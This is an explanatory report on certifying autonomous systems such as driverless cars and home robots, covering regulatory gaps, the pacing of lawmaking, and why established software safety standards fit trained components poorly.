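# Regulatory gaps and fast-changing software in the certification of autonomous systems

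## What does certifying an autonomous system involve, and where can a gap arise?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides and acts without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and some medical devices. Most of them can injure people, so public authorities want proof that they are safe. For an ordinary car, an authority sets safety rules for the vehicle and an examiner tests the driver. When an autonomous system takes over some or all of the driving, the rules for the product must also cover abilities that the driving test used to check, and this causes much of the difficulty in the field.

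In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the level of a system's autonomy from its scope. The level is high if no human needs to stand by, and the scope is wide if the system does many different things on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner has a high level of autonomy but a narrow scope, since it needs almost no supervision and only cleans floors.

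### From law to approval

The main binding rules for a robot that moves pallets around a European warehouse are in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The farm-machinery association CEMA lists the regulation's new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. One is that the robot must travel safely within a defined working area, with the help of physical borders or obstacle detection. This requirement doesn't specify how early the robot must detect a person or at what distance it must stop. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, such technical details come mainly from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write.

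A standard is a document in which experts agree on how to build or assess something. It is binding only if a law or a contract makes it so. It usually provides a means of compliance, which is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. The manufacturer applies the method and collects the evidence, such as hazard analyses, design records and the results of braking tests. The last step is approval, when the pallet robot gets a CE mark, which indicates that it meets the EU's health and safety requirements and may be sold throughout the single market. Aviation has the same sequence under other names. Fisher and colleagues list DO-178C, a guidance document on airborne software, as the primary means of obtaining approval for software in civil aircraft.

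Strictly speaking, certification means that an independent body has determined that a system meets the applicable rules. A CE mark does not always involve this, because the makers of most machines may assess their own products. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six higher-risk categories that require third-party assessment, including vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour".

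Road vehicles reach the market through either type approval or self-certification, depending on the country. Under type approval, an authority examines and approves a product design before sale. UN Regulation 185, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, follows this approach. The rules database GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a set of uniform provisions for approving motor vehicles with regard to their automated driving systems. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for cars, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority can check afterwards. If no rule covers a design, its maker cannot sell it where the law requires type approval, because there is nothing to apply under, but can usually sell it under self-certification, because there is no rule to break.

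### Trained components and operating conditions

Many autonomous systems contain a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is the detector that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Developers train it without writing down what a pedestrian looks like. They run many labelled images through the detector, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels closely enough.

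In most products the developer then freezes the weights, so every copy behaves like the one tested in the laboratory, and a test of one counts for all of them. A frozen detector can still fail on scenes unlike its training data, but it will fail on them in the same way next month. If a component keeps learning in use, two robots that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently after a year in different buildings. Fisher and colleagues observe that even the designer cannot predict with certainty what such a system will do once it has been running for some time.

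*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use. The paper therefore treats loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the binding constraint on learning after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) identifies a technical obstacle as well. It attributes the largely static state of current language models to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones.

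Whether a component is frozen or still learning has legal consequences, but the law does not clearly separate the two. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Machinery Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and that the term covers much more than many engineers would expect. Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that a frozen component is exempt from compulsory third-party assessment.

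Nobody can test a driverless car in every situation it might meet on the road. Developers narrow the problem with an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. A robotaxi company might choose the mapped streets of one city, speeds below 60 kilometres an hour, and no snow. The company then needs evidence of safety for those conditions only, but it must also show that the car can detect when snow begins to fall and bring itself to a safe stop. The defined working area in the Machinery Regulation serves a similar purpose for the pallet robot.

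### Three kinds of gap

A gap can arise when no rules exist for a particular type of system. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no regulation specific to software personal assistants, the programs that answer spoken requests and run household devices. They found only general rules for consumer electronics, data protection law, and rules for sectors, such as banking, in which the assistants offered services. An assistant may control a home's door locks, yet no rule specific to assistants required its maker to show that it would not unlock them for a stranger.

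In other cases a rule exists but assumes a human operator. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person. Gheraibia, Kilvington and Alexander point out in *Identifying applicable rules and regulations* that an artificial agent would not suffice. An amendment in force since July 2022 removed most of the problem by treating the requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. Detailed vehicle rules also assume a human operator and must be reviewed one at a time, which UN expert groups have been doing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* records that in November 2025 the groups' chairs expected delays and proposed to spread the amendments to these rules over two sessions in 2026.

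Rules for human operators leave a great deal unwritten, so deleting the word "driver" is not enough to adapt them to autonomous systems. Regulators assume that a trained pilot will behave professionally. Fisher and colleagues note, for example, that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and may sense from an odd vibration that something is wrong, even though no simulator ever reproduced it. Software has neither ability unless someone specifies it, and the rules contain no text on which to base that specification.

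The remaining kind of gap arises when a rule applies and fits well enough, but nobody has agreed how to show compliance. Walking humanoid robots in Europe are in this position now. The Machinery Regulation will cover them from January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that reviewed five documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. The one most likely to fit a factory humanoid, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, and it had no publication date. Balance matters because industrial machines usually make themselves safe by cutting their own power, and a two-legged robot without power falls over. A manufacturer thus has a legal duty to make the robot safe but no agreed test of whether it has done so.

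China has moved sooner to set standards. Its market regulator recently approved six for humanoid robots, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October. But publishing a standard may not close the gap. ISO is revising ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee complains that the proposed text covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. If Lee is right, a manufacturer could follow the new edition and still have to persuade an assessor that the robot's grip is gentle enough.

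### The home-assistant robot

A single product can fall into several of these gaps. Fisher and colleagues consider home robots such as the Care-O-bot, a wheeled machine with an arm that can tidy a room and fetch a drink. Such a robot might also issue medical reminders, assess its owner's health and offer some company. They found very little regulation specific to these robots and no settled view of what kind of product they were. Authorities sometimes treated them as industrial robots, sometimes as medical devices, especially where the robot monitored health, and sometimes as electro-mechanical devices, like household appliances. Local authorities were responsible for them in the United Kingdom, and national authorities elsewhere.

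The rules that apply to a robot depend mostly on its intended use. Suppose a company sells a robot that brings its owner a glass of water. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the edition of ISO 13482 now in force, covers such "mobile servant robots". The company then adds a function that measures the owner's pulse and judges whether to call a doctor. The motors and arm are unchanged and could hurt someone in the same ways, but the robot may now count as a medical device, with different rules and assessors. If it were used on a production line, it would be an industrial robot. The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics*, widens the scope to service robots in private and commercial use but still excludes industrial and medical applications, so a robot that combines these uses has no single standard to follow.

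A robot that learns is harder to certify because, after the assessment, its owner may teach it a new task or it may work one out for itself. Fisher and colleagues see two options: take the robot out of service while someone checks the new behaviour against the rules, or check it during operation, which requires fast and reliable methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on checking new behaviours, using a Care-O-bot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, where users could assemble new behaviours from existing building blocks. The researchers examined the robot's decisions with model checking, which searches a mathematical model of a system for violations of a stated property, and extended the checking to behaviours that users entered. However, the robot chose its actions by explicit high-level rules, which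 are much easier to check than a trained network.

### Autonomy against regulation, in 2020 and since

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues charted types of autonomous system by how wide a scope of autonomy they expected each to have in the near future and how much regulation existed for it. The home robot combined wide expected autonomy with little regulation. The researchers call the chart roughly indicative because neither quantity can be measured precisely. The table uses their ratings, in which "low" regulation means scattered, inconsistent or obsolete rules and "high" means a comprehensive and current framework.

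| System | Expected scope of autonomy | Potential harm | Regulation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | low | none | low |
| Autonomous trading system | low to medium | high | low to medium |
| Driverless train | low to medium | very high | high |
| Unmanned aircraft | medium | very high | medium |
| Self-driving car | medium to high | high | low to medium |
| Personal assistant software | high | low to medium | low |
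| Home-assistant robot | high | medium | low |

The ratings reflect how many rules there are and how coherent they are, not whether they suit an autonomous system. Driverless trains score "high", but according to the same paper, rail regulation is unprepared for more autonomy. Signalling equipment or a control centre now gives a train permission to enter the next stretch of track, and it was unclear how anyone could approve a train that made this decision itself. A high rating therefore rules out only the first kind of gap, an absence of rules.

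Regulation has since advanced furthest for cars. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. They take effect in January 2027 and require testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of one of the two texts took roughly ten years to finalise. This illustrates the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than its rules. That text relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. A safety case is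 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Rules for home robots have progressed less. The Machinery Regulation is more explicit about autonomous machines than the directive it replaces, but the revision of ISO 13482 was still awaiting final approval in September 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added duties for AI systems in general, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed those for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Engineering methods have not caught up either. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of specialists, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

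### The law that applies anyway

A system that falls into one of these gaps is still subject to general law. Negligence law requires manufacturers and operators to take reasonable care and to compensate anyone injured by their carelessness. Product liability law makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and in the EU claimants do not have to prove fault. General product safety law forbids the sale of dangerous consumer goods and lets authorities order recalls. Gheraibia and colleagues explain that the working assumption in Europe is that product liability covers a highly automated vehicle with no driver wherever a country has made no special provision.

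This cover is uneven. In about 2020, Gheraibia and colleagues thought the 1985 EU directive then in force, which protects consumers, was less likely to help where a robot does inspection or maintenance work. Its replacement, due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Countries also divide liability differently. In Belgium the driver may be liable even for something the automated system did, while German law combines strict liability for the vehicle's owner with fault-based liability for the driver.

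Liability law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. A court can find that a robot was defective, but an engineer cannot use that law to work out what stopping distance or how many test hours would have been enough. In a country that requires type approval, a company's willingness to pay damages does not exempt its vehicle from that requirement.

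## Why do rules fall behind software?

To know before anyone gets hurt how early a pallet robot must stop, an engineer needs a specific rule or standard, and somebody has to decide when to write it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that there is no good time, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can change a technology early on, before they know what harms they need to prevent. By the time they can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow", as Croy quotes him in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996).

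David Collingridge used the car to show why technology is hard to control. In 1908 designers could have altered it easily, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol, so faster regulation would not have helped. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge advised people to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that following this advice requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out, because being ready to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have worked out what monitoring air pollution would cost. Croy also doubts that ignorance is often so complete. In 1990 people could forecast the consequences of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908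 could forecast those of cars in general.

Driverless cars look more like the 1990 case. Authorities already know what crashes do to people, though not how often a trained driving system will cause them. Software should also make late corrections cheaper, since a company can change a whole fleet's code without rebuilding a road, provided the approval remains valid after the change.

### The pacing problem

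The pacing problem is about the speed of lawmaking, unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which would exist even if parliaments could pass laws overnight. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected the arguments for the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already changing. For example, officials write privacy rules around current practices, which then change until the wording no longer covers them.

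Rules fall behind partly because lawmakers write them as if nothing else will change. In 1990 the US Congress set escalating requirements for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied them to the existing limit of 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the way of measuring it. The requirements then stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed.

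Lawmaking has also slowed, at least in the United States, where agencies must produce more analysis to support each rule and then defend the rule in court. Legal scholars call this trend ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes agency lawyers who can veto parts of a draft, which leads officials to write with a hypothetical lawsuit in mind. Researchers still dispute how large the slowdown is and what causes it.

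The evidence for the pacing problem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Much of it is growth curves, such as those for transistor counts and the cost of reading DNA, and remarks by experts that the law trails their own field. Growth curves alone don't show that rules are falling behind, because a chip with twice as many transistors may need no new rule.

### What new technology does to a rule

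In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) is wary of the common description of law and technology as being in a race, because there is no common measure of how far each has advanced. She asks what goes wrong with the law when people become able to do something new, and finds four problems.

New technology can create problems that no existing law covers, as when railways endangered workers and neighbours in ways that called for special legislation. It can also make it unclear how existing law applies. Courts in Illinois had to decide whether a railway line was more like a public highway or private property, because liability for injured animals depended on it. They gave opposite answers in two cases, though the railway won both. New technology can also make a familiar word ambiguous. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule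 about "the mother" needed no definition. "Driver" has become ambiguous in a similar way, since the person who picks the destination, the company that wrote the software and a remote operator may each do some of what a driver used to do.

A rule may also be badly targeted. Bennett Moses illustrates this with the rule "no vehicles in the park", which bans an imaginary "bubble car" that is silent and harmless but may not ban a noisy "hover car" that flies over the park. Vehicle law has many real examples, such as the requirement for a particular symbol on the defroster button, which is pointless in a delivery vehicle that carries nobody. When the UN forum adopted its driverless rules in June 2026, it also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they would still apply to vehicles without a driver's controls, UN News reported. Finally, a rule may be obsolete because the premise that justified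 it no longer holds, as with a duty to keep both hands on the wheel when nobody is steering.

Bennett Moses writes about laws, but certification can also fail in the standards that support them. For example, the maker of a walking humanoid robot has a clear and sensible legal duty but no agreed test for meeting it, a problem Bennett Moses's account doesn't quite describe.

In her view, better drafting could prevent only some of these problems. A careful drafter can say whether "vehicle" includes bicycles, because bicycles already exist, but can't settle in advance how the word applies to something nobody has imagined. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes a related difficulty: lawmakers strike a balance with a particular setting in mind, and changes in how people use technology can upset it. Most traffic law was written for human drivers who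 want to avoid fines.

### Why the rules take so long

People often speak of slow rules as if they had one cause. There are several, and they call for different remedies.

Rules sometimes fall behind because the rule-makers do not know enough. Dickinson borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and no central body can collect it. Vehicle regulators have admitted to a simpler kind of ignorance. In June 2024 Dmitry Mariyasin, a senior official at the UN agency that hosts the vehicle forum, said that nobody yet knew whether autonomous vehicles would be more of a problem or more of a solution, according to SpaceDaily's *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024). Trials and crash data might help answer that question, but a faster committee would not.

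Consensus takes time even when everyone is well informed. The UN forum meets three times a year and has to win over countries, carmakers and technology companies. At ISO, a draft international standard passes only if two-thirds of the participating national members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A few unconvinced countries can therefore send a draft back for more work.

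Expertise is also scarce. Dickinson cites Gary Marchant's judgement that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to the industry's own experts for guidance. That gives established companies a chance to influence the rules. A favourable rule may be worth a great deal to one company while costing each member of the public very little, so the company lobbies harder than the public does. Dickinson uses this to argue against new rules in general, but it is less convincing as an explanation of delay, because companies' interests differ. A carmaker with no driverless model may want the rules to come late, while a rival with a working one may want them soon, preferably written around its own design. Lobbying probably explains the content of rules better than their timing.

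Rules also fall behind because each sector's law tends to stay on the path it has already taken. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, argue that authorities will regulate self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as medical devices, even if a common scheme for autonomy would work better. Path dependence means that earlier choices make it hard to change course, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

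Their comparison of American regulators supports this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft and licenses pilots. In 2022 it still required every drone to have a remote pilot in command, and it was drafting criteria for drones over 55 pounds by adapting those for piloted aircraft. With cars, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states license the driver, so driving software falls partly under each. A new type of medical device starts in the strictest category unless its maker can show that it is equivalent to one sold before 1976, or that special controls would make it safe enough. IDx-DR, a deep-learning system that looks for diabetic eye disease, reached the market through special controls, and the regulator needed no new law to allow it. An existing approval process can therefore save time when it happens to suit the new technology.

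Borson and Xu then ask how different regulators would apply one requirement, that a machine must fail safely. They expect the FAA to specify the outcome, for instance that a drone must carry out a predetermined action when it loses its radio link, and to publish guidance on acceptable methods. The vehicle regulator might instead require more than one type of sensor and let manufacturers certify themselves. The paper presents these as informed predictions. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI across many sectors, does not fit the pattern well. But legislators have postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and the UN's driverless rules have become part of the existing system of vehicle approvals, as Borson and Xu would have expected.

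### How long it takes

The table compares some rule-making intervals with one software release cycle. DO-178B and DO-178C are successive editions of the guidance on airborne software. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

| What changed | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178B to DO-178C | 1992 | 2011 | 19 years |
| ISO 26262, first to second edition | 2011 | 2018 | 7 years |
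| Typical ISO standard | proposal | publication | about 3 years |
| US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars | Act of Congress, 2008 | final rule, 2014 | 6 years, then 4 more until every new car had to comply |
| UN rules on automated driving | early drafting | adoption, 2026 | roughly 10 years |
| Tesla's supervised driving software | one release | the next | weeks to a few months |

Tesla's system is only an approximate comparison, because a human must supervise it. The camera rule is the most informative row. Many cars already had such cameras in 2008 and Congress had ordered the rule, so procedure and arguments about cost explain the six years better than ignorance of the technology does.

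The long intervals between editions in the table can look more serious than they are, because an old edition can remain useful. DO-178B mostly set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them, so companies could adopt new tools while it was in force. DO-178C put much of the new material into separate supplements. Most software releases also change nothing that a regulator would care about.

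People can now rewrite code much faster than they could until recently. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs him. One copy of the model wrote each piece of code and at least two others checked it for faults. Among other things, they caught code that compiled but would have released the same block of memory twice. By July, the programmer Simon Willison had searched an installed program for the names of Rust files and found signs that the new version was running on millions of devices (Willison,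 2026).

Bun is not safety-certified software, and no outside assessor had to accept the result. Sumner could also tell whether the new code behaved like the old, because the project already had a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Driverless cars lack this advantage because driving has no such list of right answers. If writing the code shrinks from a year to 11 days but assessing it takes as long as before, a manufacturer will spend nearly all its time waiting for the assessment and will be tempted to change less or assess less.

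### Precise rules and outcome-based rules

Regulators can make a rule last longer by leaving the method open. Borson and Xu distinguish prescriptive rules, which specify the means, from performance-based rules, which specify the outcome. The defroster symbol requirement is prescriptive, and so is a minimum diameter for an aircraft control cable. A limit on what a factory may discharge into a river is performance-based, because the factory can meet it by any method. An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule in minutes, but the rule becomes outdated as the technology it describes changes. A performance-based rule stays current longer, but compliance is harder to prove.

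Someone has to work out the details of a rule, either when it is written or when it is applied. Dickinson quotes the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who observed that precise rules take more work to write, while broad ones take more work to predict and apply. Dickinson's example is Montana, which from 1995 to 1998 required daytime drivers to keep to a reasonable speed but set no numerical limit. The state's supreme court then struck the requirement down as too vague.

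An outcome-based rule can be precise. A discharge limit sets a number for the outcome, so a laboratory can settle disputes about compliance. Safety rules for autonomous systems are usually vaguer, like Montana's. The UN's driverless rules, for example, require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but someone still has to decide how to measure competence. In practice the detail goes into guidance, which authorities can revise more quickly because it is not binding. Dickinson warns that guidance can displace open rulemaking, leaving the public with less say in what the law requires.

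Even broadly worded rules can become outdated. Congress tried to make the US Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but home video recorders led to disputes it had not foreseen. Bennett Moses concludes that drafting alone cannot keep the law current, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting it as technology changes.

### Does the law really lag?

Many scholars think the claim that law lags behind technology is exaggerated. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, maintains that law can keep up and is often far ahead. Kritikos (2018), in *What if law shaped technologies?*, a piece for the European Parliament's research service, points out that technology always operates within a legal context. Most inventions need no new law. Bennett Moses gives the electric can opener as an example, and recalls the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocking a justice of the peace who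 thought he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

Driverless cars supply some of the best evidence for critics of the idea that rules fall behind software. In June 2024, SpaceDaily reported, Mariyasin told journalists that the hype might be fading but serious work on the rules was moving ahead. Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party on automated vehicles, said then that global rules would be ready by mid-2026, and they were. The forum's officials added that rules for electric vehicles had also been ready before the cars reached the market. Safety concerns and high costs had held back driverless vehicles, and the widespread automated driving predicted a decade earlier had not arrived.

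How much this proves depends on when the technology is considered to have arrived. Damm himself said in 2024 that it was already partly on the road, though not yet in the mass market. The global rules came after the first driverless services but before mass sales. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with any general law that technology outruns regulation, because here the engineering was harder than the rule-making and took longer.

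An early rule is not always better than a late one. If a regulator had required every driverless car to carry a laser scanner, the rule would have been easy to check, but it would have shut out anyone who could reach the same safety with cameras and radar. Dickinson's example is the American anti-hacking law of the 1980s, which Congress wrote when few people used computers. As computers spread, the government's reading of it came to cover a great deal of ordinary behaviour, such as breaking an employer's computer-use policy, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

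Waiting can therefore be rational, particularly while mistakes do little harm and a trial will soon show which design works. It is harder to defend when the likely harm is severe and already well understood. Croy makes this point against Collingridge, arguing that knowing from experience which failures are dangerous can justify slower development. For example, there is less reason to wait when a home robot could fall on its owner than when it could only drop a plate.

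Dickinson goes further and would make restraint the normal policy. He thinks courts should apply the general law of negligence, product liability and fraud to new machines, and legislators should rarely add anything. This position deserves serious consideration because a court decides a real dispute, with known facts and two sides motivated to expose the weaknesses in each other's case, whereas a legislature has to guess. On this view, many supposed gaps in the law would turn out to be ordinary cases that no court has heard yet.

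The argument suits self-certification, where the courts can deal with whatever goes on sale. It works less well in a country that requires type approval. If legislators there do nothing, even a very safe driverless car stays off the market, and no case about it reaches a court.

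## Why do established software standards fit learning components badly?

Even when the rules are up to date, an assessor needs a method for checking the software, and the accepted methods date from a time when people wrote all of it by hand. DO-178C covers aircraft, IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, from chemical plants to factory machinery, and ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars. In all three, engineers write down what the software must do, then collect evidence that the code does this and nothing else. This process fails at the first step for a learning-enabled component, because nobody can specify in enough detail what it must do.

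### How conventional assurance works

DO-178C assigns software a level based on the harm a failure could cause, from A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level C is for failures that would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and level D is for minor ones. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce, from 71 objectives at level A to 26 at level D and none at level E. It also determines how independent the people who check that evidence must be (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019, *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*).

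ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent the accident. Serious hazards get a level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. In a car with no driver, engineers normally have to assume that nobody could prevent the accident. IEC 61508 also has four levels, and the highest requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for functions that run continuously.

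Developers then write requirements in layers. A high-level requirement might state that the car must brake when a person is in its path. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code to a requirement, which engineers call traceability. The links show where the program is incomplete and where it contains code that no requirement calls for, which can itself be dangerous in an aircraft. Reviewers check the requirements, design and code against one another.

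Test engineers write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Coverage is a check on the tests and the requirements. If a line of code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

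Suppose a car must brake if there is a person ahead and the car is moving, or if a passenger has pressed the stop button. This is one decision with three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Person ahead | Car moving | Button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
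| 4 | no | yes | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is a person ahead, and the result changes, so the presence of a person affects the result independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the car's movement, and tests 2 and 4 show it for the button.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and". A tester could satisfy level B with two tests, one with a person in front of a moving car and one with all three conditions false. The faulty program passes both. Test 2 in the table exposes the mistake, because the car brakes on an empty road.

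ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 work largely by listing techniques and recommending each more or less strongly depending on the level. Both recommend MC/DC most strongly at their strictest level. Fisher and colleagues note that IEC 61508 also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, at all but the lowest level. At those same levels, the standard's 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

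Engineers disagree about how much standards such as DO-178C improve safety. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on DO-178C and on Common Criteria, a computer security standard, and surveyed what practitioners had written about both. One critic called belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering". Nobody can measure a program's safety directly, so assessors look at traceability and at whether the program uses time and memory predictably. For handwritten code these are reasonable substitutes, since a developer who can't explain why a line exists probably can't vouch for what it does.

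### A pedestrian detector goes through the same steps

A requirement for the driverless car's pedestrian detector, such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", needs a definition of a pedestrian. The definition has to include a wheelchair user, a child in a dinosaur costume and a builder half hidden behind a sheet of plywood, and exclude a shop mannequin and a life-size advertisement. No engineer can turn this into complete low-level requirements. If one could, there would be little reason to train a network, because a programmer could write the detector directly.

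Monzon Diaz, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*, describes machine learning as a reversal of the usual order of software development. Programmers normally write rules that determine the software's behaviour. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples of the expected behaviour, and training produces the rules. For an object detector, the labelled images therefore serve as the low-level requirements. If the labellers ignored scooter riders, the detector will tend to ignore them too, and a reviewer won't find that decision written down anywhere.

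Traceability also fails. The detector's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, and much the same code could sort apples if it had different weights. The weights, which may number many millions, make it a pedestrian detector. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that people can't interpret these numbers, which limits how far anyone can link them to requirements. For example, a reviewer can't find a line of code that shows how the detector handles wheelchairs.

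Structural coverage can make a barely tested neural network look fully tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Coverage was informative for the braking decision because different situations took different paths through the logic. In a network, almost every image goes through the same instructions. An engineer could replace all the weights with random numbers, run one photograph through the detector and still report full coverage. Researchers have proposed counting how many neurons a set of test images activates strongly. A high count suggests that the images were varied, but it doesn't show that the network's answers were right.

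The detector uses resources predictably, since a plain network performs the same number of calculations for an empty road as for a crowded crossing. It is also repeatable, because a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. *WG-114*, a page from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a frozen network. The difficulty, as Monzon Diaz notes, is that a small change to an image can change the answer completely.

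Developers can fall back on a statistical requirement that can at least be tested, for instance that the detector must miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. If the true miss rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of detecting 30,000 randomly chosen pedestrians without a miss would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. A detector that does this therefore meets the requirement with roughly 95% confidence. The pedestrians have to be independent of one another, so 30,000 frames of the same few hundred people would not be a valid test.

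However, the result applies only where the pedestrians resemble those in the test. Suppose a detector misses one wheelchair user in ten and nobody else. In a city where one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall and just meets the requirement. Outside a hospital where one in 20 uses one, the unchanged software misses one pedestrian in 200, 50 times the limit.

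Evidence about how a trained network behaves can also become invalid when the network is converted for deployment. Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for the much smaller one in the vehicle or aircraft, often by rounding the weights to save memory, which can change some of its answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that checking the individual software and hardware items can't confirm that the network still behaves as trained, so engineers have to assess it in the integrated system.

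### Hazards that nobody listed

Conventional assurance also depends on a good list of hazards. Fisher and colleagues find that current approaches to certification often assume that the set of hazards is finite and will not change during the system's lifetime, and that engineers can identify every hazard beforehand. If so, engineers can estimate each risk and add safeguards where needed.

The controller of a factory press comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a pedestrian detector doesn't. The detector could cause only a few kinds of accident. The car could hit someone, or it could brake hard for nobody and another car could run into it. But countless situations could lead to these accidents, such as low sun on a wet road or a person bending down behind a parked van. The situations also change. When rental electric scooters spread through many cities in about 2018, a detector trained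 on older images would have had to deal with people who stand upright and move as fast as a bicycle.

Fisher and colleagues expect that, without better methods, existing approaches will stifle autonomous systems in all but the most static environments. Trained components are only part of the reason. Handwritten driving software would have encountered the same scooters, and any machine that works among the public will run into hazards its designers did not list. Learning in use makes this worse because changes in the machine's own behaviour can create new hazards even when its surroundings stay the same.

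### New standards for aircraft

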